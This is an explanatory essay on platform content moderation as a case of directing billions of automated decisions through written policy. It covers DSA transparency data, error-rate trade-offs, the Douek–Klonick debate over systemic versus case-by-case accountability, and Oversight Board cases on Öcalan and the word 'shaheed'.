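# Platform content moderation as a precedent for directing mass automated decisions through policy

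## How platforms decide billions of cases by written policy

Content moderation means deciding which posts, videos, product listings and accounts to leave up, restrict or remove from an online platform. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and their competitors do this mostly under their own rules. A small staff writes the rules, and software and a large workforce, much of it outsourced, apply them. The people who write a rule see almost none of the cases it is used to decide. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study based on workshops with 33 people who work in or around the field, cites the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, among others, for the view that enforcing such rules worldwide has proved "an impossible challenge". Platforms nevertheless enforce them continuously. Moderation is therefore a long-running test of whether people can direct a mass of decisions by writing policy,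 and of how closely the results match what the writers intended.

### One post, start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a cook posts a photo of a chef's knife to a social network with the caption "Coming for you tonight, Marc". Marc is a friend, and the two are cooking against each other at a dinner party.

The platform's content policy, its published rules on what users may post, forbids credible threats of violence. That rule is too short to settle cases, so staff also write internal guidance, which is unpublished and sets out in more detail how reviewers and machines should apply the policy. Under Facebook's early guidance on threats, reviewers took down a post if it specified any three of four details: a time, a place, a method and a target. The cook's post specifies a time (tonight), a method (a knife) and a target (Marc).

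Before any person sees the post, a classifier, a program that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule, gives it a score of, say, 0.83 (these numbers are invented too). Staff have set the threshold for acting on a post without further review at 0.95, and posts that score between 0.70 and that threshold go to a reviewer, who probably works for a contractor. According to Blackwell, a typical outsourced moderator reviews hundreds of items a day, spends seconds on each, and works from memorised policies that change often. This reviewer counts three elements and removes the post. The platform would have acted without a reviewer if the score had been 0.97, and would have left the post up at 0.60 unless another user reported it.

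Whether the removal was a mistake depends on which text is used to judge it. The post meets the internal test for removal, but it isn't a threat.

The cook now gets a notice. In the European Union, platforms must send one under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the law that sets their duties on moderation, appeals, risk assessment and reporting. The notice, called a statement of reasons, must give the reason for the restriction and cite the law or term of service behind it, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. According to *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van de Kerkhof, Goanta and colleagues, 2024), Article 24(5) of the law also requires online platforms to send an anonymised copy to a public database "without undue delay".

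If the cook objects, they can appeal within the platform or go to an outside dispute body. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026) mentions both options. A second reviewer who understands that the post is a joke can restore it.

Finally, the platform counts its actions and estimates how often it was wrong. According to the European Commission, the DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report at least every six months, and must also assess their risks and undergo an independent audit every year. If jokes like the cook's turn up often among the errors, policy staff, who will very likely never see the cook's own post, can add an exception to the guidance or move the threshold, and the change then applies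 to every later post.

### How many decisions

On 2 September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3,804,771,378 statements of reasons for the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. They came from 367 platforms, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. The database counts only restrictions. A post that is scored by a classifier but not restricted produces no statement, so platforms make more judgments than the total shows, and nobody outside the companies knows how many more.

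Most of this total probably has little to do with speech. Maynard, in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, a blog post about making the database searchable, reports that Google Shopping alone files the large majority of statements, almost all of them for delisted products. The post's volume figure seems unreliable, since it gives a couple of billion filings a month, while the official total implies about 630 million. But a little official evidence also suggests that shopping platforms file most statements. On a results page of the European Commission's *Search "Statements of reasons"* tool, in a copy of 24 June 2026, all fifty rows came from Google Shopping or AliExpress, though one page is not enough to estimate their share. The 180-day total on that date was 2,420,441,145. It had grown by more than half in ten weeks, which is a reason for caution about any single reading.

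*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) gives a better figure for social media. It counts every statement that eight social platforms sent to the database in the second half of 2025, a total of 630.27 million. Facebook filed 184.06 million, TikTok 169.25 million and Pinterest 169.07 million. Instagram and YouTube filed a little over 50 million each. Snapchat, X and LinkedIn together filed fewer than 3 million, though X's number is low more because of what it files than because of what it removes.

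Reported automation varies just as widely. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated and Facebook marked none, although Facebook's own reports describe extensive automation, so the 43% figure is a rough indication at best.

Still, even a rough count shows that a policy writer could read only a small fraction of these statements. Facebook files about a million a day. Someone who read one every ten seconds for eight hours would get through 2,880, or about one in 350.

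### From gut feeling to rulebook

In mid-2006 YouTube had sixty people to review every video that users flagged. Ten of them, working in shifts around the clock, handled breaches of the terms of service using a one-page bulleted list that covered things like animal abuse, blood and nudity. Facebook's guidance was also about a page long, and Charlotte Willner, who moderated there in those years, remembered the training as little more than "Feel bad? Take it down."

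Legal theorists call that kind of instruction a standard, such as "Don't drive too fast," and contrast it with a rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour. A standard works well enough among people who already agree on what it means, as Facebook's first moderators mostly did. They were recent graduates in the San Francisco Bay Area, judging posts by users who were still largely American students.

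That didn't last, because users spread across the world and uploads multiplied. YouTube users uploaded twenty hours of video a minute in 2009 and forty-eight in 2011. Facebook opened an office in Dublin in 2009 and another in Hyderabad, with an outsourcing partner, in 2010. Dave Willner, who wrote most of Facebook's first long rulebook in 2009, saw that forty reviewers told to delete racist speech would disagree about which speech was racist. In his draft of about 15,000 words, he tried to replace value judgments with things a reviewer could observe. He later said that you can ask people to delete photos of orange hats, but not photos of ugly clothes. The threat test came out of the same effort, under his colleague Jud Hoffman. By 2018 the rulebook was over eighty pages long. Facebook's public Community Standards came after the internal rules and drew on them.

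Platforms first automated the decisions that required the least judgment. The tool PhotoDNA converts known images of child sexual abuse into numerical signatures and uses them to recognise copies during upload, even altered ones. Around 2014, the set of known images contained about 720,000. Copyright matching and spam filtering were also automated. For nearly everything else, review still began with a user report as late as 2018.

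Trujillo and colleagues found that 99.90% of Facebook's statements for late 2025 concerned actions that Facebook classed as taken on its own initiative, under its own terms. Blackwell notes that many companies now use machine learning to detect likely violations and in some cases to act on them. Those models learn from examples that large numbers of low-profile workers have labelled by hand. Willner's kind of rule presumably made labelling easier, because once someone has broken a policy down into visible features for a stranger in another country, they have done much of the work of writing labelling instructions.

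### Who directs the decisions

In November 2006 the Thai government announced that it would block YouTube unless Google, its owner, removed twenty videos. Some showed doctored pictures of the king with feet on his head. Nicole Wong, a Google lawyer, travelled to Thailand, and she and her colleagues agreed to block all the videos there except those that criticised the military. This is decision-level direction, in which a person decides or approves each case.

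Willner's rulebook is policy-level direction, in which people set the rules, settings and checks for a class of decisions but do not decide the individual cases. Choosing 0.95 as the threshold for threats is also policy-level direction, though it may look like a technical chore.

The reviewer who removed the cook's post barely fits the decision-level definition. A person did decide the case, but in seconds, by checking three elements of a test someone else wrote. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) address this kind of worry in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which is mainly about autonomous weapons, with self-driving cars as a second case. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for control, because the human may lack the information to judge or the power to change the parts of the process that matter. They instead propose two conditions that a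 system must meet.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people meant to direct it. If the facts those people care about changed, the system's behaviour would change to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error but turned out to be relying on the background. Most of the wolf photos had snow in them, so the classifier would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

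Written rules can fail in this way too. The people who wrote the threat test cared about danger, but the test checks for a time, a place, a method and a target. Danger and these details usually occur together, but in the cook's case they did not. An orange hat is a proxy for ugly clothes, just as snow is a proxy for wolves. When platforms moved from standards to rules, they accepted some errors of this kind in return for consistency.

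Two features of the condition make it useful for moderation. First, the system may track the reasons of people other than its operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers, so policy-level direction can count as real control, at least in principle. Second, they do not require the system to be perfectly reliable. How much reliability is enough depends on the system's purpose, and someone has to set that level.

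The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using a system to understand both the system and their own responsibility for what it does. In the paper's example of failure, programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon. None of them meets the condition, even though they all mean well. A similar failure could occur on a platform if an engineer knows that the classifier misreads jokes, but the head of policy, who answers for the removals, has seen only a reassuring accuracy figure.

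A system can meet both conditions and still be bad. A platform would meet them if it faithfully carried out a bad policy under staff who knew exactly what they were doing.

### Counting the errors

Tracking comes in degrees, so anyone who wants to know how well a platform does it needs counts. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 posts against one rule, with these invented results:

| | Platform acted | Platform left the post up | Total |
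|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Broke no rule | 80 | 98,920 | 99,000 |
| Total | 800 | 99,200 | 100,000 |

The 80 are wrongful removals, or false positives, where the platform acted on posts that broke no rule. The 280 are missed violations, or false negatives. Precision is the share of posts acted on that broke the rule, here 720 out of 800, or 90%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform acted on, here 720 out of 1,000, or 72%. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall.

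Prevalence is how common violations are. In the table, it is 1% of posts. A platform can also measure it by views, which may give a quite different figure. If the 100,000 posts drew 10 million views and the 1,000 violating posts drew 20,000 of those, prevalence would be 0.2% of views.

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the platform treated correctly. In the example it is 99.64%, but a platform that never removed anything would still score 99%. Real reports have the same problem. In the figures that Trujillo and colleagues gathered from the platforms' own filings for late 2025, Facebook reports an accuracy of 1.0000, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the system misses almost half the violations despite its near-perfect accuracy. The gap is wider in YouTube's figures for user content, which show an accuracy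 of 0.9892 and a recall of 0.0015.

A precision of 0.96 is high for any one post, but it still leaves many people in the cook's position. If it held for all 184 million of Facebook's statements, about 7.4 million of those actions in six months would have been wrongful. Applying it to all of them is a stretch, since the company reports the figure only for automated moderation. The case for judging moderation by its design and overall pattern of errors starts from the fact that nobody can argue over that many actions one at a time.

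## The argument for judging the system rather than the single case

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues for the systems view, which holds that people should judge moderation by its design and its overall pattern of errors rather than by single decisions. Most proposals for holding platforms to account instead copy the courts, where the usual remedy for a wrong decision is an appeal to a higher court. They would give each user notice of the rules, a reason for any action and a chance to appeal. Douek argues that on a large platform this approach produces "accountability theatre rather than actual accountability".

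An article by Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, attacks what she calls the standard picture of moderation, in which a platform's policy team works like a legislature, moderators apply its rules to one post after another, and unhappy users appeal up a hierarchy. Meta encouraged the comparison when it presented its Oversight Board, which rules on selected moderation cases, as a kind of supreme court. Douek discussed a draft of the article with Hendrix (2022) on the podcast *The Sunday Show*. She said that platforms know the picture is incomplete but find it convenient, because regulators who accept it don't look far into the rest of the company.

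Set out as premises and a conclusion, her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A large platform makes so many decisions that some will always be wrong.
2. The people who run it therefore have to choose which kinds of error they would rather have.
3. The decisions that matter most come before anyone reviews a post.
4. Correcting a single error leaves its cause in place.
5. So accountability should attach to the design of the system more than to the outcome of single cases.

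### From rights in each post to rates of error

The point about unavoidable error comes from an earlier article, *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021), which describes how platforms at first borrowed the habits of American free-speech law. A decision-maker asked which category a post fell into, and if it was protected speech, the speaker's right overrode every competing interest. Douek calls this approach "posts-as-trumps", after the trump card that beats the others.

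The categories became hard to defend. Facebook added exceptions to its rule on female nipples for breastfeeding, childbirth, health and protest. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2017 that Facebook's hate speech rule protected white men but not Black children, because the company counted gender, but not childhood, as a protected characteristic.

Douek thinks platforms then drifted towards proportionality, mostly without saying so. Courts in most countries outside the United States use this method to decide cases about rights. A rule-maker may limit speech for a legitimate purpose, but needs stronger reasons for more severe limits and must choose the mildest measure that works. For a misleading post, that might be a label or slower distribution instead of removal. She favours the method partly because the rule-maker must say openly which interests lost and why. Critics of proportionality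 reply that weighing everything in context makes outcomes hard to predict.

Douek's argument for judging systems rather than single posts depends on probability as well as proportionality. Proportionality alone isn't enough, because courts apply it one case at a time, and a platform with enough judges could in principle do the same for every post. But a rule that is proportionate on paper may still produce a great many errors once people and software apply it millions of times, so the people who write it have to account for those errors when they decide whether to adopt it.

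Her example is Facebook's ban on ads for medical face masks, imposed on 6 March 2020 to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. A month later the *New York Times* reported that Facebook's automated systems were hindering volunteers who sewed masks for medical staff. BuzzFeed reported that scammers' mask ads were still running. Stricter enforcement would probably have stopped more scammers but also more volunteers. Even someone who was sure the ban was right in principle had to decide how many volunteers it was worth blocking.

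Arithmetic is nearly enough to show that errors are certain. Even if 99.9% of Facebook's roughly one million daily restrictions were correct, it would still wrongly restrict about 1,000 posts every day.

The choice between errors can also be expressed as a number. Suppose the invented platform that wrongly removed 80 posts and missed 280 violations raises its threshold, and now wrongly removes 30 and misses 450. It avoids 50 wrongful removals but misses 170 more violations, which is an improvement only if a wrongful removal is more than 3.4 times as bad as a missed violation (170 divided by 50). Staff can measure the 50 and the 170, but whether 3.4 is too high is a judgment about harm. They make that judgment when they choose between the two thresholds, even if they have never thought about it. It should presumably come out differently for death threats than for nudity.

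The answer can also change with circumstances. Before some elections and the trial over George Floyd's killing, Facebook announced that it would slow the spread of posts and enforce its rules more aggressively. Platforms say they don't do this all the time because it causes many more wrongful removals. Douek told Hendrix that she found the trade-off reasonable, but that having no way to check the claim was totally unacceptable. Moderation is easy for anyone who doesn't care about wrongful removals. In Douek's extreme example, Chinese censors who want to suppress discussion of the tennis player Peng Shuai's disappearance can remove every mention of tennis.

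### Decisions that come before any review

Platforms often remove a post for reasons unrelated to what it says. Around the 2016 American election, Russian operators spread a lot of material that was not very objectionable in itself, such as Bernie Sanders colouring books. Platforms later began acting against such campaigns because the accounts worked together and lied about who ran them. A reviewer who compared one of those posts with the content policy would find no violation and wrongly conclude that the removal was a mistake.

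Douek gives several more examples of choices that a single post can't reveal. Companies pool terrorist images in a shared database and act on matches. During the pandemic, platforms deferred to the World Health Organization on what counted as misinformation. They also decide which fact-checkers to hire, for which languages, and what happens to a post that a fact-checker calls false. Douek said she had looked hard and could not find out how often TikTok took posts down on that basis. Product design can also change what people do before any moderator is involved. Twitter began asking users who were about to share an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first, and by the company's own count, 40% more people then opened it.

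The abstract of Douek's Stanford talk, *The Administrative State of Content Moderation*, states that the most important decisions concern the system and are made before any single post is reviewed. Her examples make a good case that these decisions are important, but they don't show that they are more important than the review of posts. It's hard to see how anyone could compare a fact-checking contract with a million removals. But the argument doesn't need that comparison. If decisions about the system have large effects, and no review of a single post can address them, then a law that provides only for such reviews leaves those decisions unsupervised.

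### What a single correction leaves in place

A second reviewer can restore the cook's post about Marc on appeal. But even a fast, polite and correct appeal doesn't change the guidance, so the next cook's joke will be taken down too.

Cory Doctorow's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (Pluralistic, 2022) summarises the draft of Douek's article and lists her four reasons against focusing on single cases. Such cases reveal little about problems in the system, appeals do little to fix those problems, reasons given for one decision don't explain how the system works, and changes that help individuals can leave the group worse off.

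Careful appeals take reviewers' time, and most people who appeal want their own posts restored rather than someone else's removed. A law that requires increasingly thorough appeals therefore favours people who post over people harmed by posts, and it may slow down reviewers' other work. Whether this happens, and how much it matters, depends on how many staff a platform has and what they would otherwise be doing. Douek gives no figure for the effect in the interview.

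Regulators can also influence the choice between errors without meaning to. Douek complains that they set ever-shorter deadlines for removing posts while also expecting platforms to consider each post in context. A platform that can't do both will probably meet the deadline, because regulators can easily check whether it did. According to Pluralistic, she treats the removal of Palestinians' posts during violence in Gaza, and of Syrians' evidence of war crimes, as foreseeable results of demands for speed and of how platforms had balanced errors. *Governing Online Speech* had already warned that laws punishing platforms over individual cases would fail to bring accountability and might not protect the people harmed by platforms' decisions.

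### An older argument about benefit claims

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made a similar argument about government benefits decades earlier. In "The Management Side of Due Process" (1974) and the book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), he argued that when an agency decides claims in bulk, management controls can do more than hearings to make its decisions accurate. Lawyers tend to think of due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, as a hearing.

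A hypothetical agency shows why he might be right. It decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 10,000 of them wrong, refusing 6,000 people who qualify and paying 4,000 who don't. Of those it wrongly refused, 3,000 ask for a hearing and 1,500 win. The hearings therefore correct 15% of the errors, but none of the wrongful payments, because the people who received them have no reason to ask for a hearing.

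Now suppose a manager re-examines 1,000 randomly chosen files. She finds about 100 errors, 40 of them caused by one badly worded question on a medical form. If the sample is representative, rewriting the question would prevent around 4,000 errors the following year. However, she has done nothing for the thousands of people whose files weren't in the sample, and someone who has just lost their income might reasonably prefer the hearing.

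Missed violations in content moderation are like the wrongful payments because the person who gained from the error has no reason to report it. Douek makes this point about the run-up to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when people discussed their plans in private groups whose members were happy to break the rules and had no reason to flag one another's posts.

The comparison with benefits agencies is weaker in other respects. A legislature decides who qualifies for a benefit, so a reviewer can check an agency's files against a text the agency didn't write. A platform writes its own rules, so it can make errors disappear from its statistics by changing a rule. It also earns money from the people whose posts it judges. These differences are one reason Douek's proposals go beyond telling platforms to manage themselves better. In a Jotwell review of the draft, the legal scholar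 Ari Waldman places the proposals in the tradition of collaborative governance, in which companies make the front-line decisions and regulators supervise how they organise that work.

### Four remedies and how they would work

Douek thinks American regulators have to focus on how platforms are organised and what they disclose, because the Constitution would stop regulators from telling a platform what error rate to achieve or which errors to prefer.

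One proposal is for the people who enforce a company's rules to report to a different chain of managers from the people who lobby governments or pursue growth. Nobody would measure the enforcement staff's performance by advertising revenue. Reporting on Facebook had described lobbyists and growth teams interfering in enforcement decisions. Appeals might undo some of that interference, but only for the people who appealed. Separating the departments would prevent it, and banks and government agencies already use this kind of separation. It would do less to protect the writing of the rules, because a growth team that can't touch a decision about one politician's post can still lobby colleagues for a softer rule about politicians, unless the separation covers policy staff too.

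Platforms would also publish a moderation plan every year and later report on whether they had followed it. The plan would explain the purpose of each rule, how the platform meant to enforce it and what might go wrong. For the threats rule, staff might have to write that reviewers misread jokes between friends, and say what they intended to do about it. Douek expects the plans to make companies think ahead and to give outsiders a record they can use to criticize them. Other companies could learn from the plans, and the public could comment on them. She prefers this to the risk assessments in the EU's Digital Services Act, which cover harm to society, because people disagree about how much harm speech does to society. Judging a company by its own plan avoids that dispute, but it also gives the company a reason to write an undemanding plan.

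Quality assurance and audits would have people systematically re-check decisions, as the manager did with her files. Douek wants companies to disclose how their errors are distributed, which would show where enforcement is weak. She also wants them to disclose whether milder measures such as labels work. She admits that nobody agrees on what quality means in moderation, but says "the only thing worse than trying to define 'quality' is not trying." A common worry about audits is that companies will improve whatever the auditors can count.

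The last proposal, aggregated claims, would replace separate appeals for each post with one review of all the adverse decisions in a category over some period. Suppose a reviewer examined every removal under the threats rule in March and found that a fifth were jokes. The reviewer could recommend an exception for jokes, and the platform could then restore all those posts together, even if the people who posted them never complained. Of the four proposals, this one stays closest to the interests of individual users. But it may share the main weakness of appeals, because if "adverse" means adverse to the person who posted, the review will miss threats that the platform left up.

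Doctorow admired the article but found its critique much clearer than its recommendations. Waldman warns that compliance programmes of this kind can themselves decline into managerialism and theatre.

### Klonick's reply

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, wrote the 2018 article "The New Governors", one of the works that Douek criticises. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) agrees with Douek that moderation is a system, that perfection is impossible, and that decisions on single posts often come too late and offer too little. She rejects Douek's account of who got this wrong, and the conclusions Douek draws from it.

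According to Klonick, the standard picture is a straw man. Douek's footnote for it cites eight works without explaining why they represent the field, and Klonick finds in them what Douek calls missing. "The New Governors" described the vast majority of moderation as an automatic process. Rebecca MacKinnon's 2012 book *Consent of the Networked* describes a system of pattern-matching software and human review just before the line that Douek quotes. Douek also quotes Kyle Langvardt on the legal habit of demanding a hearing, but he was only describing that habit, and he went on to say that challenges to single removals would not "translate to anything systemic". Klonick also sees no evidence that scholars led lawmakers to fixate on famous cases, and thinks the press or the lawmakers themselves are more likely responsible.

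Klonick is right about the scholarship, judging by the evidence she presents. But this barely weakens the systems view, which does not depend on what scholars used to believe. If legislators are writing laws around individual appeals, those laws have the same faults whoever inspired them, and Klonick herself calls the critique of them valid.

Her second objection is more serious because it challenges the premise that correcting a single error leaves its cause in place. Single decisions are parts of the system and are connected to its other parts. Klonick's 2018 article described how the human review of flagged posts sent signals back to the automated filters, which changed regularly as a result. In 2019 a terrorist livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook added the video to its database of banned material, but for days people uploaded copies altered to get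 past it. Staff around the world hunted down the copies and eventually devised a new method of detection. They probably learned what the old filter missed from the particular copies that got through.

The cook's case also supports Klonick. Suppose the platform adopts Douek's quality assurance and the removal turns up in a random sample. The second reviewer follows the same guidance as the first, counts the same three elements and records a correct decision. Neither reviewer can see on the screen that Marc is a friend or that there is a dinner party, but the cook could explain both in an appeal. A random sample gives a fairer estimate of how often reviewers depart from their instructions, but a complaint can show that the instructions are wrong. If a platform dropped appeals to pay for audits, it might report better figures but understand its mistakes less well.

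Klonick's third objection is that Douek presents a choice between a first wave that got things wrong and a second that will get them right. She fears this framing will help undo the notices, reasons and appeals that advocates struggled to obtain, which she thinks could work alongside systemic reforms. She also doubts that the new measures would escape the charge of theatre, citing Ethan Bernstein's research on factories, which found that closer observation can lead workers to hide what they are doing.

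Klonick worries most about enforcement. Douek would have a government agency oversee the reforms, with a view to more specific standards later. Klonick thinks it would be dangerous to let an agency enforce an undefined idea of quality over citizens' speech, particularly in automated filtering, which users can't see. Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, give another reason to worry about filtering. They distinguish preventing objectionable speech from punishing it afterwards, and argue that prevention operates as a form of censorship. An agency that pressed platforms to reduce missed violations could easily push them towards prevention.

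### What Douek's text offers in response

Douek's published article is less of an either-or than Klonick suggests. Klonick herself quotes Douek's sentence that the tools of reform need to be "expanded beyond individual error correction", which means adding to the existing tools, not discarding them. Douek also states in a heading that review after the event can be systemic, and aggregated claims are an attempt to make it so. She allows that a single error may be a sign of a wider failure, though not proof of one.

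She was less careful in the interview, where she told Hendrix that laws based on individual appeal rights would be a waste of time and that her first message to legislators was to stop. She also wanted them to move away from treating individual users' rights as the priority. A reader who came to the article after the interview could fairly conclude that she would abandon the appeals. The published text came later and probably deserves more weight, but Klonick's alarm has some basis.

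The canary comparison would be more useful with a way to tell which errors point to a wider fault. If a tired reviewer misreads a word and removes a post, that one error among 1,000 a day is not evidence of a wider fault. The removal of the cook's joke is different because the reviewer followed the guidance exactly. Anyone who applies the same guidance to a similar joke will get the same result, so this one case is enough to expose a fault in the rule. The platform would need a sample to find out how common such jokes are.

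The Oversight Board has done something like this. According to Dangerous Speech Project's *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale Starting with Israel and Palestine*, the board used one case to recommend clearer exceptions for news reporting and neutral discussion in Facebook's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. It also recommended an independent examination of whether Facebook had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including through automation. Campaigners had asked for a wider audit than this in public comments on the case. The episode supports both scholars to some extent, since the important question was about the system, as Douek would say, but it reached the board through a single case.

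### Facts and values in the argument

Some of Douek's premises can be tested against evidence. The premise that errors are inevitable is about as well supported as an empirical claim can be. There is also good evidence that upstream decisions have large effects, although nobody has shown that their effects are the largest. Corrections leave the causes of errors in place on some platforms at some times, depending on whether anyone studies the corrections and changes the guidance or the classifier. Douek says there is no evidence that giving users more information and more time to argue leads to more accurate decisions. That is a fair challenge to people who want longer appeals, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that appeals fail. Her own remedies were also largely untested on platforms when she proposed them.

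Other parts of the argument are value judgments, such as how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed violation, and whether speech may be traded off the way agencies trade off other interests. Douek points out that in most of public administration, officials weigh the benefit of extra procedure against its cost, and she thinks speech has been exempt from this but can't remain so at this scale. Klonick answers that speech is special in law and in democracy, and ought to be.

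The conclusion also depends on a view of what accountability is for, which the numbered premises don't include. If its only purpose is to improve the overall pattern of errors, a platform should spend its next million dollars wherever it prevents the most harm, even if that means closing the appeals desk. But if a platform owes an answer to each person it has wronged, whatever the error rate, it must keep the desk open even when audits would prevent more errors for the same money. No finding about scale can settle which view is right. Douek's facts do support a weaker conclusion, that accountability has to cover the design of the system as well as the single case, and Klonick seems to accept this. The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes duties of both kinds.

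Judging the overall pattern still requires judging single cases. An auditor who reports that 4% of removals were wrongful must first decide, for each post in the sample, whether it broke a rule. Douek regards arguments over particular posts as endless because people disagree about values, and some of that disagreement will affect the audit. Asking only whether the platform followed its own rules helps, since people who dislike a rule can still agree on what it says. But a removal like the cook's can be correct under the internal guidance and wrong under the published policy, so the auditor's figure depends on which text the auditor applies.

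## Writing the rules, instructing reviewers and making exceptions

The published policy and the internal guidance differ mainly because they have different readers. Users want to know roughly what they may post, while a contractor reviewing several hundred posts needs to know what to do with each one. *Allocating Responsibility in Content Moderation* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2021) divides moderation into four tasks: defining the policies, identifying posts that they may cover, applying them to each post and resolving the case. A few people at headquarters define the policies. Most reviewers have never met them and know what they intended only from what they wrote.

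### Who writes a rule

Much of what outsiders know about this work concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, because its Oversight Board asks the company questions and publishes many of the answers. Meta's Content Policy team updates the rules. According to Meta, the team relies on input from operations, engineering, legal, human rights, civil rights, safety, communications and public policy staff. The public policy staff deal with governments.

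A larger change can take most of a year. In March 2023 Meta began to revise how it removes people and groups from its list of dangerous organisations. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, staff did research, consulted outside experts and assessed whether the new process would be workable. They discussed the proposal at an internal Policy Forum in December, and Meta announced the change in January 2024. Its account leaves out who made the final decision.

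Checking whether rules are workable favours rules like those Dave Willner wrote for Facebook, which rely on what a reviewer can see in the post itself.

### One rule, from principle to instruction

Facebook's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations shows how many layers can separate a principle from an instruction. The Oversight Board's *Öcalan’s isolation*, a decision of 2021, sets out most of the layers as they stood early that year:

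| Layer | Content | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent and disrupt real-world harm | Yes |
| Rule | Remove support or praise for violent groups and the people involved in them | Yes |
| List | The groups and people the rule covers | No |
| Definition | A "call to action in support" directs an audience to do something to further a listed group or its cause | No |
| Default | A call to free a terrorist counts as support unless the context shows otherwise | No |
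| Exception | Users may debate the conditions in which a listed person is confined | No |

Each layer replaces a harder question with one the reviewer can answer more easily. Nobody can work out in seconds whether a post will contribute to violence, but a reviewer can check whether it names someone on a list and urges people to act. The drawback is that the reviewer may never think about harm. The exception in the last row exists because policy staff noticed that the definition and the default would otherwise catch posts they did not want to remove.

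### The exception that Facebook lost

On 25 January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan with a caption about ending his isolation in a Turkish prison. Öcalan is a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the United States, the EU, the UK and Turkey class as a terrorist organisation. The user suggested raising the subject through hunger strikes, protests, legal action, op-eds, reading groups and memes. The post didn't mention the PKK or ask for Öcalan's release.

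Facebook's software flagged the post, and on 12 February a reviewer removed it as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK. Facebook told the user that it couldn't hear an appeal because the pandemic had reduced its review capacity. A second reviewer looked at the post anyway and agreed with the first. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which selected the case on 20 April, according to Meta.

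Facebook found the exception only while preparing its explanation for the Board. Staff had written it in 2017, partly in response to international concern about Öcalan's imprisonment, but they had not shared it across the policy team or transferred it when Facebook moved to a new review system in 2018. It remained in a training annex that reviewers could technically open but would have struggled to find, and for about three years they removed posts without applying it.

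Facebook restored the post on 23 April. It told the Board that the reviewer did not have access to the exception, and on 29 June it still hadn't put the exception back into the reviewers' guidance. Its public explanation, in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding the Support of Abdullah Ӧcalan* (2021), was that "an existing policy was not properly applied", which sounds like a reviewer's mistake.

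Policy-level direction clearly failed here. People at Facebook had considered almost exactly this situation and written down what should happen, and the system then did the opposite. The tracing condition wasn't met either, because the policy team in charge of the rules didn't know that one of them was missing. As with the cook's joke, an auditor working from the same guidance would probably have marked the removals as correct.

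The Oversight Board blamed secrecy for much of the delay. If the exception had been public, any user who had a post about Öcalan's prison conditions removed could have cited it. Facebook worried that people would use detailed rules to get harmful posts past reviewers, and the Board accepted this as a real concern. That concern is a weaker reason for hiding an exception that allows debate about solitary confinement, though presumably some people would disguise praise as a human rights complaint.

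Facebook told the Board that it was "not technically feasible" to work out how many posts it had wrongly removed. It didn't collect error rates for individual rules within the policy, or for exceptions that existed only in the internal guidance. It did count errors by human reviewers separately from errors by automation, but refused to give the Board those figures.

The Board also held that the reviewers should have left the post up even without the exception, because a call to discuss solitary confinement doesn't further the PKK's violent aims. That seems right, but the internal definition also covered furthering the group's "cause". A reviewer in a hurry could easily read a call for hunger strikes on behalf of the PKK's founder as furthering that cause, and two reviewers did.

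### A rule that reviewers applied as written

Reviewers followed Meta's instruction on the word "shaheed", but the instruction itself was flawed. "Shaheed" is an Arabic word that many other languages have borrowed. English speakers usually translate it as "martyr", but people also use it for those who die in accidents, in war or as victims of terrorism, and it is also a surname. Meta treated every use of the word for a person on its list as praise and removed the post. It also did not apply the exceptions that normally allow users to report on, neutrally discuss or condemn listed people.

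The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, an advisory opinion published in March 2024, gives examples of posts that would break Meta's ban on using the word for listed people even though they do not praise violence. In one, a resident complains about the state of a local road that is named after a listed person and has "shaheed" in its name. In another, a human rights defender uses the word while condemning a government for executing a listed person without trial. Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounts for more removals under its rules than any other word or phrase.

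Meta acknowledged that it was probably removing a lot of speech that nobody had meant as praise, "particularly among Arabic speakers". It had started to reconsider the ban in 2020 and identified two alternatives, but the people it consulted couldn't agree on which was better. Meta kept the ban and, in February 2023, asked the Board what to do. By then, Meta had known for at least two years that the rule no longer matched its reasons for having it.

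Some invented numbers show why a company might keep such a rule. Suppose 1,000 posts call a listed person "shaheed", and 300 of them are praise. A complete ban removes all 1,000. Reviewers will almost always agree, since they only have to recognise a word and a name, but only 30% of the removed posts are praise. Now suppose reviewers judge each post in context and get 85% of each kind right. They remove 255 posts that are praise and 105 that aren't, so the share of removals that are praise rises to 71% and wrongful removals fall from 700 to 105. But they also miss 45 posts that praise terrorists, and if their mistakes are independent, two reviewers will agree on only about three posts in four.

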